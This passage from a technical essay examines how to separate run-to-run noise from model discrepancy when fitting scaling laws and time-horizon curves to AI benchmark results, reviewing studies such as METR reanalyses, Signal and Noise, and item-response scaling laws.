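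Other models resemble GPT-5 in this respect. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 AI models on 228 tasks. If a common-slope logistic curve gave the correct success rate for every cell, all the runs would agree in about 60% of cells. They agreed in 83%. Nguyen and Fithian represent the excess agreement as correlation between runs, but explain that it arises because the fitted formula only approximates each cell's success rate, which is model discrepancy.

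Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, gives each task its own difficulty. The approach comes from item-response theory, which psychologists developed for exams in which both students and questions differ. The probability that AI model j passes task i is

p_ij = 1/(1 + exp(−a_i(A_j − b_i))), with b_i = c + k log t_i + e_i.

A_j is the AI model's ability, b_i is the task's difficulty, and a_i measures how sharply the task separates strong AI models from weak ones. The term e_i is the part of the difficulty that human time doesn't explain, a discrepancy that all the AI models share on that task. Moss estimates that one standard deviation of e_i is equivalent to a 4.7-fold increase in task length.

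This variation matters when interpreting an 80% horizon. Suppose an AI model passes a one-hour task of typical difficulty 80% of the time. On a third of one-hour tasks its odds of success are ten times higher, and on another third they are ten times lower. Its success rates on the easy, typical and hard tasks are then 98%, 80% and 29%, which average 69%. The hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones raise it, because a success rate of 80% has less room to rise than to fall. The length at which the average success rate is 80% is therefore shorter than an hour.

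Moss argued that METR reports the horizon for tasks of typical difficulty, and that this overstates the average-based 80% horizon about tenfold. Kwa replied that METR's curve is closer to the average, because the fit near one hour, for example, includes every attempt at every task of about that length. Barry agreed. Moss then withdrew the claim about typical tasks but still doubted that METR's figure corresponds to the average, because the method never explicitly averages over differences in difficulty.

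Estimates of the 80% horizon still differed widely. For a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated 42 minutes, while Moss estimated about 110 minutes for a typical task and 5 minutes for the average over tasks. Barry's Bayesian analysis, which also used the average, gave 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent AI models.

Barry had used only tasks with measured human times, and suggested that the gap came from the expert estimates of human time. Moss treated the recorded times as exact, so any error in them increased the apparent variation in difficulty, which lowers the average-based horizon. Moss had already named the lack of a model of human times as a weakness, and expects that adding one would bring the typical and average horizons closer together.

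One of Moss's readers later built such a model from the individual human attempts. The errors had much heavier tails than the lognormal distribution that Barry assumed for SIMEX, and a Student-t distribution predicted held-out attempts considerably better, so a few recorded times may be wrong by very large factors. However, increasing the assumed error of the expert estimates did not change the results much.

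Moss also fitted four curves for the growth of ability with release date: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. Since horizons are on a log scale, the straight line means that they grow exponentially. All four curves fit the data about equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly. The 95% interval for when the 50% horizon reaches 125 years is June 2031 to October 2033 with the straight line and July 2028 to March 2032 with the quadratic.

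Kwa objected that METR has data back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that most of the alternatives to exponential growth would fit the earlier trend poorly. Moss then added the older AI models, but the four curves still fit about equally well. More runs would measure each AI model's ability more precisely, but they would not help much to choose between the curves, because they would not add AI models or release dates to constrain the fit.

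### Residuals that AI models share

Item-response models can represent discrepancies that several AI models share. An analyst can also look for these directly, by checking whether the residuals are correlated. Let e_ij be the residual of AI model j on task i, and g_ij the gap between its true success rate and the prediction. If the noise is independent between AI models and the predictions are fixed, then for two different AI models j and k

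E[e_ij e_ik] = g_ij g_ik.

The noise averages out, as it did when we multiplied the residuals of two runs in the same cell. Here the second run comes from a different AI model, so the method works even with one run per cell. It detects only the part of the discrepancy that the two AI models share, whereas repeated runs of one AI model detect all of it.

In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Ududec calculated the correlations between residuals from METR's original logistic curves. The residuals of different AI models were correlated across tasks, with a clear block pattern in which some groups of models tended to deviate from their curves on the same tasks. The residuals of different tasks were also correlated across AI models. Independent noise would not produce either pattern.

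Ududec then tried a curve that divides a task into n steps, all of which the AI model must complete. If π_i is the chance of completing step i after completing the earlier ones, the success rate is

p = π_1 π_2 … π_n = exp(−Σ −log π_i).

Ududec assumes the sum grows roughly as a power of task length, and adds one effect for each AI model and one for each task. Without the task effects, this has the same form as the Weibull curve Barry tried.

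The block pattern between AI models disappeared with the new curve. This is weaker evidence for the step-by-step theory than it may seem, because if a task is unusually hard for every AI model, a separate effect for that task will absorb the shared error whether or not tasks consist of steps. Moss's difficulty term should do much the same. A fairer test would add task effects to the logistic curve too, then compare the two curves' residuals.

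The correlations between tasks remained, and Ududec doesn't know why. One possible explanation, as with *HoF-Bench*, is that different AI models are good at different kinds of task, which a single ability score cannot represent even when each task has its own difficulty.

Residuals can be correlated across AI models because a task is unusually hard for AI, or because its human time is wrong or its scoring script is faulty, since either error can affect every model that attempts the task. Distinguishing these causes requires timing more people on the tasks with the largest shared residuals and checking how those tasks are scored.

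### A curve with a flat section

Nguyen and Fithian looked for a shared error in the shape of the curve. They replaced log t in the common-slope logistic with a flexible function that never decreases:

log[p_j(t)/(1 − p_j(t))] = α_j − βf(log t).

The function f converts human time into difficulty and is the same for all 26 AI models. The reanalysis also fitted a fuller item-response version, with separate difficulties for tasks and task families and a beta-binomial distribution for repeated runs.

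They tested both versions by dividing the 79 task families into five groups and predicting each group from the other four. Both versions had a better average score than the common-slope logistic under all 12 combinations of three task weightings and four accuracy measures, though the differences for most individual AI models were within the margin of error. METR had earlier tried a separate flexible curve for each AI model, which did not beat the common slope. With a shared curve, results from all the AI models help estimate its shape, so the extra flexibility adds much less noise.

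The fitted f is nearly flat from about 2 to 30 minutes and roughly linear elsewhere. Tasks in the flat range are similarly hard for AI, even though the longest take humans about fifteen times as long as the shortest. An AI model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows a tenfold increase for both.

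For AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. This can happen because the bootstrap keeps the shape of the curve fixed. The estimates for the strongest AI models hardly change, so the flat section does not explain why Opus 4.6's horizon was so sensitive to the choice of curve. Nguyen and Fithian also assume the human times are correct. If the recorded times are especially unreliable between 2 and 30 minutes, that could also make f look flat there.

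The fuller model estimates each AI model's ability separately from its horizon. After rescaling, these abilities match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the fuller model's own horizons do. METR's horizon depends on results across the whole suite, so it can be a good summary of overall ability even when it is a poor estimate of the task length at which the success rate is 50%. For an AI model in the flat range, an analyst can still use METR's horizon to rank it against others, but the curve with the flat section is better for estimating the 50% length.

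## Held-out tests of benchmark predictors

Nguyen and Fithian's curve predicted left-out task families better than the standard one. A comparison like this ranks predictors but doesn't measure how far the best one is from the truth, because part of every held-out error is noise that no predictor could avoid. With R runs per cell, the noise adds the same r/R to every predictor's expected squared error, so METR's leave-one-family-out test could rank curves without estimating r/R. To measure the best predictor's distance from the truth, the analyst has to subtract r/R, as in the noise-corrected residual. This is easy with held-out scores because their noise is independent of the fitted curve, so the analyst doesn't have to allow for the way fitting shrinks residuals.

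When the predictor is a scaling curve, the held-out score usually belongs to an AI model larger than any used to fit the curve. Random variation in that model's training then also counts as noise.

### Noise and scaling-law error

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a cheaper way to measure this noise than retraining. Developers save copies of an AI model, called checkpoints, as training proceeds, and benchmark scores move up and down between them. The study defines two quantities for each benchmark:

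noise = standard deviation of the last n checkpoints' scores / their mean;

signal = (highest score − lowest score among AI models trained with similar computing power) / the mean score.

The data cover 30 benchmarks and 465 AI models with up to 32 billion parameters, although 120 of these models are the last 30 checkpoints from each of four training runs. To check whether checkpoint noise tracks other sources of training noise, Heineman and colleagues also trained ten one-billion-parameter models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks with more checkpoint noise also had more noise from initial weights (R² = 0.82) and from data order (R² = 0.86). Checkpoint noise is a good guide to which benchmarks are noisy, but these correlations don't show that the three kinds of noise are equally large.

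Developers often train small AI models on several datasets and assume that the best dataset will also be best for a large model. Dataset rankings held up better at the larger size on benchmarks with a higher ratio of signal to noise (R² = 0.626), while neither signal nor noise alone predicted this well. Longer benchmarks were not always less noisy. A set of about 30,000 machine-written questions was noisier than 300 questions from ARC Easy, a school science test. One possible reason is that a change in a model's weights shifts many answers together, so adding questions doesn't average out the noise.

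For the scaling-law test, Heineman and colleagues used a predictor with two steps. The first predicts the loss on a benchmark's correct answers from the number of parameters N and training tokens D, and the second converts loss into a score:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E, then score = a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b.

In one test, a predictor fitted to small AI models was used to predict the benchmark scores of a 13-billion-parameter model. Prediction errors tended to be larger on benchmarks where the large model's scores were noisier across its last 30 checkpoints (R = 0.653, R² = 0.426).

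A correlation across benchmarks can't show that noise causes 43% of the error. If the error were exactly ten times the noise on every benchmark, the correlation would be perfect, but noise in the target score would account for only about 1% of the squared error.

Part of the correlation may also come from the units, since error and noise are both expressed as percentages of the score, and a low score inflates both. The predictions missed by 7.46 percentage points on both GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and GSM Symbolic P2, a harder variant. The large model scored about 36% on GSM8K and 4.5% on the variant, so the relative errors were 21% and 165%. The noise was lower on the variant in percentage points (about 0.7 compared with 1.3) but higher relative to the score (16.5% compared with 3.7%).

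Comparing the sizes of the error and the noise directly is more informative. The last column below gives the error when Heineman and colleagues averaged the last five checkpoints of each small model before fitting. They averaged the large model's checkpoints whether or not they averaged the small models'. All figures are percentages of the large model's score.

| Benchmark | Noise | Prediction error | Error after averaging |
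|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday sentence completion) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 4.5 | 3.9 | 0.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.7 | 20.6 | 10.6 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.2 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 1.4 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | 0.8 | 19.7 | 20.4 |

Of the 29 benchmarks with figures for both error and noise, 17 had an error more than five times the noise. Only five had an error clearly within two standard deviations. HumanEval+ and TriviaQA had errors of similar size, but only the HumanEval+ error could easily be due to chance.

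Extrapolation can amplify noise, so a large ratio does not by itself prove that the formula is wrong. If the small models solve almost none of the problems, their scores barely constrain where the curve starts to rise, and a small change in those scores can change the prediction substantially. Something like this probably happened on GSM Symbolic P1, another variant of GSM8K, where averaging the checkpoints raised the error from 178% to 550%.

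The averaging experiment helps to tell these cases apart. Averaging five checkpoints cuts the standard deviation of checkpoint noise by a factor of 2.2 if the noise is independent. On GSM8K the error halved, so noise in the small models' scores may well have mattered. On ARC Challenge the error only went from 8.44 percentage points to 8.43, even though averaging changed the small models' scores by roughly the size of their noise. Other noise of similar size, such as variation between training seeds, is therefore unlikely to explain the error, and the most likely cause is the formula.

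Heineman and colleagues replaced each benchmark's usual score with bits per byte, which measures how improbable the AI model finds the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. This lowered the relative prediction error on 73% of benchmarks, but reducing the noise did not always reduce the error. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 1.5 to 64.8, but the error also rose, from 5.1% to 6.6%. On SQuAD, a reading test, the ratio rose from 23.8 to 29.0 and the error rose from 7.6% to 27.8%. The errors are only loosely comparable because the two measures have different scales, but reducing the noise clearly doesn't ensure that the prediction formula is right.

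### Misfit behind a good overall fit

An analyst can also look for misfit in the pattern of the residuals. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, fitted a scaling law to 26 AI models that answer questions about images. The predicted share of wrong answers is

L(N, V) = e_∞ + A/N^α + B/V^β,

where N is the size of the language part of the AI model, V is the number of tokens that represent the image, and e_∞ is the error that remains however large both become. They fitted the five constants separately for each of 20 combinations of model series and benchmark. The data are 650 benchmark scores, one for each AI model at each combination of benchmark and image size.

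Together the 20 fits have an R² of 0.898, and their residuals average about zero with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points. But the average residual rises from −3.7 percentage points for the scores with the lowest observed error to +1.4 for those with the highest. Zhao and colleagues call this a systematic trend.

The trend is weaker evidence of misfit than it looks, because they grouped the scores by observed error, and each observed error includes its own residual. A score that is low by luck is more likely to land in the lowest group and bring a negative residual with it. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the residuals are uncorrelated with the predictions, so the slope of the residuals against the observed values is

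Cov(e, y)/Var(y) = Var(e)/Var(y) = 1 − R²,

which is about 0.10 here. This holds whether the residuals come from noise or from a wrong formula. The whole trend of 0.051 would follow if the average errors in the lowest and highest groups were 50 percentage points apart. The observed errors have a standard deviation of about 13 points, so a gap of that size between the extreme groups is plausible. Plotting the residuals against the predicted error, or against N and V, would avoid the problem.

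The size of the residuals is better evidence of misfit. The 650 scores rest on 536,781 answers, or about 826 per score. Even if every answer were a coin toss, the run-to-run noise in an average of 826 answers would have a standard deviation of 1.7 points, which would account for 18% of the residual variance. The true upper limit is somewhat higher because some benchmarks have fewer questions than average, but the actual noise should be well below it because AI models answer many questions the same way every time. Most of the 4.1 points is therefore probably discrepancy.

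Zhao and colleagues also tried other formulas, and the results give some idea of where the discrepancy comes from. A version that multiplies the effects of N and V had a 53% larger sum of squared errors than the original. Adding an interaction term to the original reduced the sum by only 3%, so a missing interaction of that form is not the main problem. The problem may be the inputs, because larger AI models in a series often have a different image encoder, which N doesn't include.

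In the results for single questions, about 31% of the combinations of question and model series had an average accuracy below 20%. In this group, the probability of the correct answer rose by an average of only 0.014 from the lowest quarter of computing power to the highest. But it rose by more than 0.05 in 32% of cases and fell by more than 0.05 in 28%. A curve fitted to the average would be almost flat and fit well, but it would miss both the rises and the falls on individual questions.

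### A test with criteria fixed in advance

Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, used repeated measurements to test a scaling law directly. They trained small language models on between 25,000 and 3.2 million words, either from recordings of young children's homes or from synthetic conversations with a two-year-old. At each of eight sizes they drew three training sets, and used the variation between them to weight the fit of a power law,

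L(W) = L_∞ + A/W^β,

where L is the loss on new text and W the number of training words.

Before looking at the results, they set five criteria for an adequate fit:

1. The exponent β is plausible and precisely estimated.
2. The power law clearly beats a straight line in log W and is not clearly worse than a quadratic, according to AICc, a score that penalises extra parameters.
3. The weighted R² is at least 0.98, with no very large residuals and no long runs of residuals with the same sign.
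4. When the analyst leaves out each size in turn, the curve predicts at least seven of the eight within two standard deviations, with an average error not much above the quadratic's.
5. The three draws give consistent results.

None of the main fits passed all five checks, for either kind of text or either size of language model. The fit for the smaller model trained on the home recordings had a weighted R² of 0.965, which many readers would take for a good fit, but the straight line's AICc was 13 lower than the power law's. In representative analyses, the curve's predictions were within two standard deviations for zero to two of the eight left-out sizes.

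Three draws give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so even a correct curve should miss some measurements. If the noise is normal and the analyst estimates its standard deviation separately at each size, a single new measurement falls within two estimated standard deviations of the truth about 82% of the time. That is six or seven sizes out of eight, far more than zero to two.

There are two reasons to interpret the failure cautiously. The draws were nested, with each larger training set containing the smaller ones, so an unusual draw could push several neighbouring points in the same direction. Every language model also made 20 passes over its data, although other settings usually worked better when Feng and Frank tried them. The curve might have been closer to a power law with better training, and they don't reject power laws in general. The outcome was also loss, not a benchmark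 score. The design would still suit a benchmark analyst, because the replicates measure the noise and the left-out sizes show whether the curve misses by more than that noise.

### Differences between model families

Many predictors add terms for the ways AI models differ instead of treating everything off the curve as error. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, did this with 285 AI models from 170 families, such as Llama 3, on 12 benchmarks. Each AI model has four abilities, and the vector of abilities for model i in family l is

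θ_i = α_l + βᵀx_i.

The inputs x_i are the logarithms of model size and training tokens, and their product. The term α_l moves the whole family up or down. A logistic curve converts a weighted sum of the abilities into an expected benchmark score μ, with a minimum that accounts for lucky guesses.

The family term is a discrepancy term, though it isn't called one. It is equivalent to giving each ability a Gaussian process whose kernel is 1 for two AI models in the same family and 0 otherwise. What the analyst learns about Llama 3's small model therefore applies fully to its large one but not to models in other families. However, families average fewer than two AI models each, so many have only one member, and the data can't separate such a family's deviation from the model's own.

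Scores vary around μ according to a beta distribution with variance

μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ_j),

where φ_j is a constant for benchmark j. This leftover variance covers run-to-run noise and any remaining discrepancy. Cai and colleagues fitted it to leaderboard scores, and with one score for each AI model on each benchmark it is impossible to estimate the two parts separately.

However, if the answers are independent, a single run of n questions has a noise variance of at most μ(1 − μ)/n, so noise can make up at most a share (1 + φ_j)/n of the leftover variance. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and φ_j = 199. At an average score of 50%, the leftover standard deviation is 3.5 points, and noise accounts for at most 20% of the leftover variance. If φ_j were near 1,000, noise alone might explain all of the leftover variance.

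Cai and colleagues predicted the scores of held-out AI models such as Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2 72B from fits that included smaller models in the same families. They excluded fine-tuned versions of the test model with the same size, because including them would have made the task too easy. Nearly all of the 95% prediction intervals contained the observed scores.

This result supports the intervals more than the predictor, because a poor predictor can also achieve good coverage with wide intervals. Most of the intervals were narrow, but those for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, were much wider. The width came mainly from the leftover variance, not from uncertainty about the parameters, so including more AI models in the fit would not narrow the intervals much. More runs would reduce only the part of the leftover variance that is noise.

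### Item-response scaling laws

In *Item Response Scaling Laws*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) modeled performance on individual questions, using the same kind of item-response curve that Moss used for METR's tasks. Ability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Once the analyst knows the questions' properties, such as their difficulty, a new AI model needs to answer only a few of them.

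Truong and colleagues estimated these properties from AI models trained on five data mixtures and held out 20 other mixtures. For each held-out mixture, they estimated the ability of small models from 50 questions per benchmark, extrapolated it to one billion parameters, and checked whether the predicted ranking of the mixtures was correct. Their method matched the traditional scaling law on three of ten benchmarks and beat it on four. On BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, it found no useful trend.

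A ranking test can't measure the discrepancy. If the predictor is ten points too high for every mixture, it will still rank them perfectly.

HellaSwag is one of the least noisy benchmarks in Heineman and colleagues' data, although Truong and colleagues explain the three failures partly by describing it and BoolQ as extremely noisy. At one billion parameters, HellaSwag's signal-to-noise ratio was 11.8, compared with 6.6 for ARC Challenge, where the new method worked. Truong and colleagues' other explanation fits better. HellaSwag's questions are similar in difficulty and none separates AI models sharply, so each gives little information. A sample of 50 questions is too small to make up for this, as the full benchmark can with its thousands.

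Their second experiment used repeated runs. It covered 12 AI models and 120 questions, with up to 2,500 attempts at each question, and predicted pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If p_i is the success rate on question i, then over n questions

pass@k = (1/n) Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k].

In each of 100 random splits, Truong and colleagues held out four AI models and used 50 attempts per question to predict the curve computed from all the attempts. The item-response method had a smaller error than the traditional method for nearly every combination of AI model and benchmark. They show the error sizes only in charts.

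Noise probably explains much of the traditional method's disadvantage, because that method puts the observed pass rates straight into the formula. If the true success rate on a question is 1%, pass@100 is 63%. But 50 attempts will all fail about 60% of the time, and the formula then gives zero. Averaged over all possible outcomes, it gives 35%. Adding more such questions doesn't help, because the formula is curved, so the errors don't cancel. Truong and colleagues removed questions with extremely low success rates, which limits the damage. For k up to 50 there is a standard unbiased formula, which they used for the true curve but not for the traditional prediction.

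The item-response curve avoids this by using data from other questions and other AI models, but it has its own discrepancy. With 50 attempts at a question that an AI model solves half the time, the observed rate has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, so a curve that is typically off by 5 points is more accurate. With 2,500 attempts, the standard deviation falls to 1 point and the observed rate becomes more accurate than the curve. The advantage that Truong and colleagues found for the curve therefore applies to small numbers of runs and must eventually reverse as runs are added, unless the curve is exactly right.

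Their method does not make this trade-off explicitly. They fit the pass rates with a beta distribution that has a single precision parameter, so a rate from 50 attempts counts the same as one from 2,500. A beta-binomial, which they list as future work, would use the number of attempts and separate the noise from the stable deviations. They report that two AI models are enough to estimate question difficulty accurately in simulations. But they generated the data from the item-response curve itself, so there was no discrepancy, and they added noise with a standard deviation of only 1 percentage point, equivalent to 2,500 attempts at a 50% success rate. The simulations therefore barely test whether the method can tell noise from discrepancy.

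### How close these studies come to Kennedy and O'Hagan

| Study | Held out | Size of held-out error | Repeated measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heineman and colleagues | One 13-billion-parameter AI model, 30 benchmarks | From 0.4% to 306% of the score | Successive checkpoints |
| Feng and Frank | Each of eight training sizes in turn | At most two of eight within two standard deviations, in representative fits | Three training sets per size |
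| Cai and colleagues | Larger members of known families | Nearly all scores inside 95% intervals | None; leaderboard scores |
| Truong and colleagues, training compute | 20 of 25 data mixtures | Measured by ranking only | None; probabilities of the correct answer |
| Truong and colleagues, repeated attempts | Four of 12 AI models | Below the traditional method's for nearly all pairs | Up to 2,500 attempts per question |

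None of these studies, nor Zhao and colleagues', fits a Kennedy–O'Hagan discrepancy together with noise that differs between tasks, though each has some of the parts. Feng and Frank measured the noise and found a misfit, but did not include a term to correct it. Cai and colleagues included a correction shared by related AI models but did not measure the noise. Nguyen and Fithian's fuller analysis of METR's data comes closest because it models both shared errors and repeated runs, but it has no Gaussian process for the remaining error.

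Truong and colleagues' repeated attempts would suit a direct test. With 2,500 attempts at a question, the noise in the pass rate is at most one percentage point. If a prediction for a held-out AI model misses that rate by more, almost all of the gap must come from discrepancy, from error in the fitted parameters, or from an error that all the attempts share. An analyst could apply the full method to only five or 20 of the attempts, use it to divide each gap into noise and discrepancy, and compare the result with the gap measured from the other attempts.

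## A calibration procedure and its limits outside the tested range

None of the studies above applied the full set of methods to benchmark scores, but together their results suggest an order of work for an analyst who can still choose what to run:

1. Decide what θ means, and over which tasks.
2. Repeat runs across every source of variation that the prediction should average over.
3. Estimate the noise r(x) before fitting the predictor.
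4. Fit θ with equal weights and again with noise-based weights, and treat disagreement as a warning.
5. Add a constrained discrepancy.
6. Test the result on whole task families and whole AI models left out of the fit.
7. Report noise and discrepancy as separate intervals.

### Before fitting

When a predictor has the wrong shape, the best θ depends on the mix of tasks. In the earlier time-horizon example, changing the mix alone moved the horizon from 2.0 to 5.8 hours. Reweighting can correct a benchmark's mix of task lengths, but it can't add kinds of work that the benchmark leaves out. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.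 Work inside a company is messier than a benchmark, and the companies may judge success differently, so these ratios don't prove that the horizons are wrong for benchmark tasks. But to predict performance on internal research, an analyst would need to calibrate on tasks of that kind.

The evaluator then has to choose what to vary between runs, because an error that all the runs share will look like discrepancy. Suppose server load shifts all of a day's scores by the same random amount, with a standard deviation of four points. The benchmark has 100 tasks, each with a noise variance of 0.16 per run, and the evaluator has enough money for ten runs of each. If all the runs take place on one day, the average score has a standard error of 4.2 points. Running each task twice a day for five days costs the same and reduces the standard error to 2.2 points. Spreading out the runs doesn't help with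 causes that the evaluator can't vary, such as a faulty scoring script or, for most people, the training seed of a frontier AI model.

The analyst should estimate r(x) from the scatter within cells before fitting the curve, so that errors in the curve can't affect the estimate. *Calibration and Sensitivity* describes a similar precaution for slow simulators, which Liu, Bayarri and Berger named "modularization" in 2009. They fitted the fast approximation to the simulator without field data, because in a joint fit one component can compensate for a fault in another. Estimating the noise separately loses some statistical efficiency, since the residuals also carry information about it. With only two or three runs per cell, that loss matters, and the analyst has to pool the estimates across tasks or use a prior.

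### Fitting

If the predictor has the right form, equal weights and noise-based weights should give nearly the same θ. The analyst needs to know how much disagreement to expect by chance. When the predictor is right and the weights are accurate, the variance of the difference between the two estimates is approximately

Var(θ_equal) − Var(θ_weighted).

The earlier example fitted a constant predictor to two tasks with true success rates of 0.9 and 0.5. With 20 runs of each task, the equal-weight estimate has a standard error of 6.5 points and the weighted one 5.8, so their difference has a standard error of 3.1 points. The two estimates will differ by 9.4 points on average, about three times the standard error of their difference. An analyst who sees such a gap should expect a sizeable model discrepancy and keep the equal-weight estimate, which still converges to the best-fit value θ*.

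Agreement between the fits is weaker evidence. If two tasks have true success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, both have a noise variance of 0.09 and therefore get equal weights. The two fits then agree exactly, even though a constant prediction of 0.5 is 40 points off on each task.

Adding a discrepancy term stops the error bars on θ from shrinking around a wrong value, and a constraint on the term, such as orthogonality, limits how far it can trade off against θ. For benchmarks, the analyst should usually include a separate deviation for each task as well as a smooth curve, because task length explains only part of difficulty. This step is least reliable when the benchmark has few distinct inputs. The data then provide little information about the kernel's spread and length scale, so the analyst should repeat the fit with several plausible values of each. An orthogonal discrepancy is also the wrong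 choice when θ has a true value of its own, such as a ceiling set by broken tasks.

### Checking and reporting

Tasks in the same family tend to share errors. If the discrepancies of two such tasks have a correlation of 0.8, knowing one exactly reduces the standard deviation of the other by 40%. This correlation improves predictions in a test that leaves out single tasks, but not predictions for a new family.

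The same is true of AI models from one developer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a capability index. The leading score on this index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that the 2024 change was really a change at OpenAI. The slope of Anthropic's trend also roughly doubled, but only in late 2025. If an analyst leaves out AI models at random, the fit will still include others that the same developer released at about the same time. Leaving out a whole developer is a harder and fairer test, but its result will be noisy because there are so few leading developers.

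Reporting separate intervals for noise and discrepancy shows how much additional runs could reduce the uncertainty. Suppose a predictor gives 80% for a new task and the analyst wants a range for the average of 20 runs. The noise has a standard deviation of 8.9 points and the discrepancy 6, which combine to 10.8. With 200 runs, the noise falls to 2.8 points, but the total only falls to 6.6. More runs cannot bring the total below the 6 points of discrepancy, and a reader given only the combined figure of 10.8 could not see that limit.

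ErnestScribbler found a similar contrast in METR's data. Allowing for uncertainty in the human task times widened the horizon intervals by only 14%, far less than a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons. Separate intervals can still be misleading if all the runs share an error.

### More runs or new tasks

Suppose an AI model passes one-hour tasks 80% of the time on average, and its true success rates on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points. The variance of a single outcome is then 0.16, of which 0.04 comes from differences between tasks and 0.12 from run-to-run noise. If an evaluator has 20 runs to estimate the average success rate, running one task 20 times gives a standard error of 21 points, while running 20 tasks once each gives 9 points. Running ten tasks twice each gives 10 points and also lets the evaluator estimate the noise.

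If the question is whether the curve is wrong about one particular task, it is best to use all 20 runs on that task. Adding runs is also better than adding tasks when tasks are expensive to write, as the earlier formula for the best number of runs implies.

New tasks help most where the data have gaps. Suppose the evaluator has run a one-hour task 20 times, with a noise variance of 0.16, and wants to estimate the discrepancy for a two-hour task. If the discrepancy is smooth, with the kernel from the first section, its standard deviation at two hours is 8.1 points. Another 20 runs of the one-hour task would reduce this to 7.5, but 20 runs of a four-hour task would reduce it to 6.6. METR (2026) lists the need for more tasks and its modelling choices as separate sources of uncertainty, and reports that the modelling choices matter more as AI models approach the limit of the suite.

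For a scaling curve, the equivalent of a new task length is an AI model trained with a different amount of computing power. An evaluator can't produce a model trained with more computing power than any existing model.

### How the correction fades

Suppose a scaling curve predicts a score six points too low for the largest AI model tested, and the evaluator has done enough runs to remove the noise. The discrepancy there is exactly +6 points. The analyst uses a zero-mean Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel, a prior standard deviation of 6 points and a length scale of one tenfold step in training compute. For an AI model d steps larger, the correlation with the known discrepancy is

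ρ = exp(−d²/2),

so the correction is 6ρ and its standard deviation is 6√(1 − ρ²). One step out, ρ is 0.61 and the correction is 3.6 ± 4.8 points. Two steps out, ρ is 0.14 and the correction is 0.8 ± 5.9. The predictor is then almost back to its original forecast, although it was wrong about the largest AI model anyone had tested.

The stated uncertainty about the discrepancy also stops growing with distance from the tested range. Its variance is the prior variance of 36 minus whatever the data explain, so its standard deviation can never exceed 6 points. Uncertainty about θ may still widen the total.

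An analyst can choose a prior that behaves differently. If the discrepancy instead follows a random walk that moves by a typical 6 points per step, the correction stays at its last known value and its uncertainty keeps growing:

| Tenfold steps beyond the data | Zero-mean squared exponential | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 ± 4.8 | 6 ± 6 |
| 2 | 0.8 ± 5.9 | 6 ± 8.5 |
| 4 | 0.0 ± 6.0 | 6 ± 12 |

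Kennedy and O'Hagan's original discrepancy had a linear mean, according to *Calibration and Sensitivity*, which uses a zero mean for simplicity. With a linear mean, the correction would continue along a straight line outside the tested range, but that line is hard to separate from any slope in the predictor itself. We can't tell from scores inside the tested range which of these priors is right outside it, because all of them can fit those scores well.

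Past forecasts give some idea of realistic errors. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) fitted S-shaped curves to scores from smaller language models and predicted the scores of larger ones. Predictions for models with ten times more compute had a mean absolute error of 6 points. If the errors are normally distributed, that implies a standard deviation of 7.5 points, well above the 4.8 in the example, though the 7.5 also includes errors in the fitted curve. Errors were larger for predictions further ahead in compute. Single tasks were harder to predict than whole benchmarks, and a few had very large errors. These results come from AI models of 2023 or earlier, so they don't cover changes developers have made since.

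### Changes that reruns could not have revealed

In August 2025, Benjamin Todd forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. If the standard deviation were 6 points, the 62-point miss would be more than ten standard deviations.

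Todd's figure was a quick judgement rather than the output of a fitted curve, but the reasons it missed also apply to curves. He couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so he often guessed halfway between that trend and the older one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that, when progress is steady on a log scale, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%. A careful look at old scores could have corrected the mistake about scale, but rerunning the AI models available in August 2025, however many times, would not have shown which trend would continue.

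The forecast error in percentage points also depends on where the score sits on its S-curve. A forecast with the right shape but nine months late would have predicted about 40% when the true score was 94%. Discrepancy measured in points will therefore be small while a benchmark is nearly unsolved and then grow suddenly, which is another reason to model it on the log-odds scale.

Some forecasts have been more accurate. Three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within his intervals or were on course to. In a survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. However, the same forecasters underestimated progress on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench by 20 points.

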